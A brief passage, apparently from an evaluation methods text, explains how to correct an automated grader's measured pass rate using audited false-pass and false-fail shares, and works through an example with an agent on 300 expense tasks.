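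The error rates let readers correct a score. If *P* is the measured pass rate, *u* the share of passes that are wrong and *v* the share of failures that are wrong, the estimated true rate is

*P*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *P*)*v*

Suppose a grader passes an agent on 61% of 300 expense tasks. Accountants check 100 randomly chosen passes and 100 randomly chosen failures. They reject two of the passes and accept six of the failures. The agent's estimated true pass rate is therefore 0.61 × 0.98 + 0.39 × 0.06, or about 62%.
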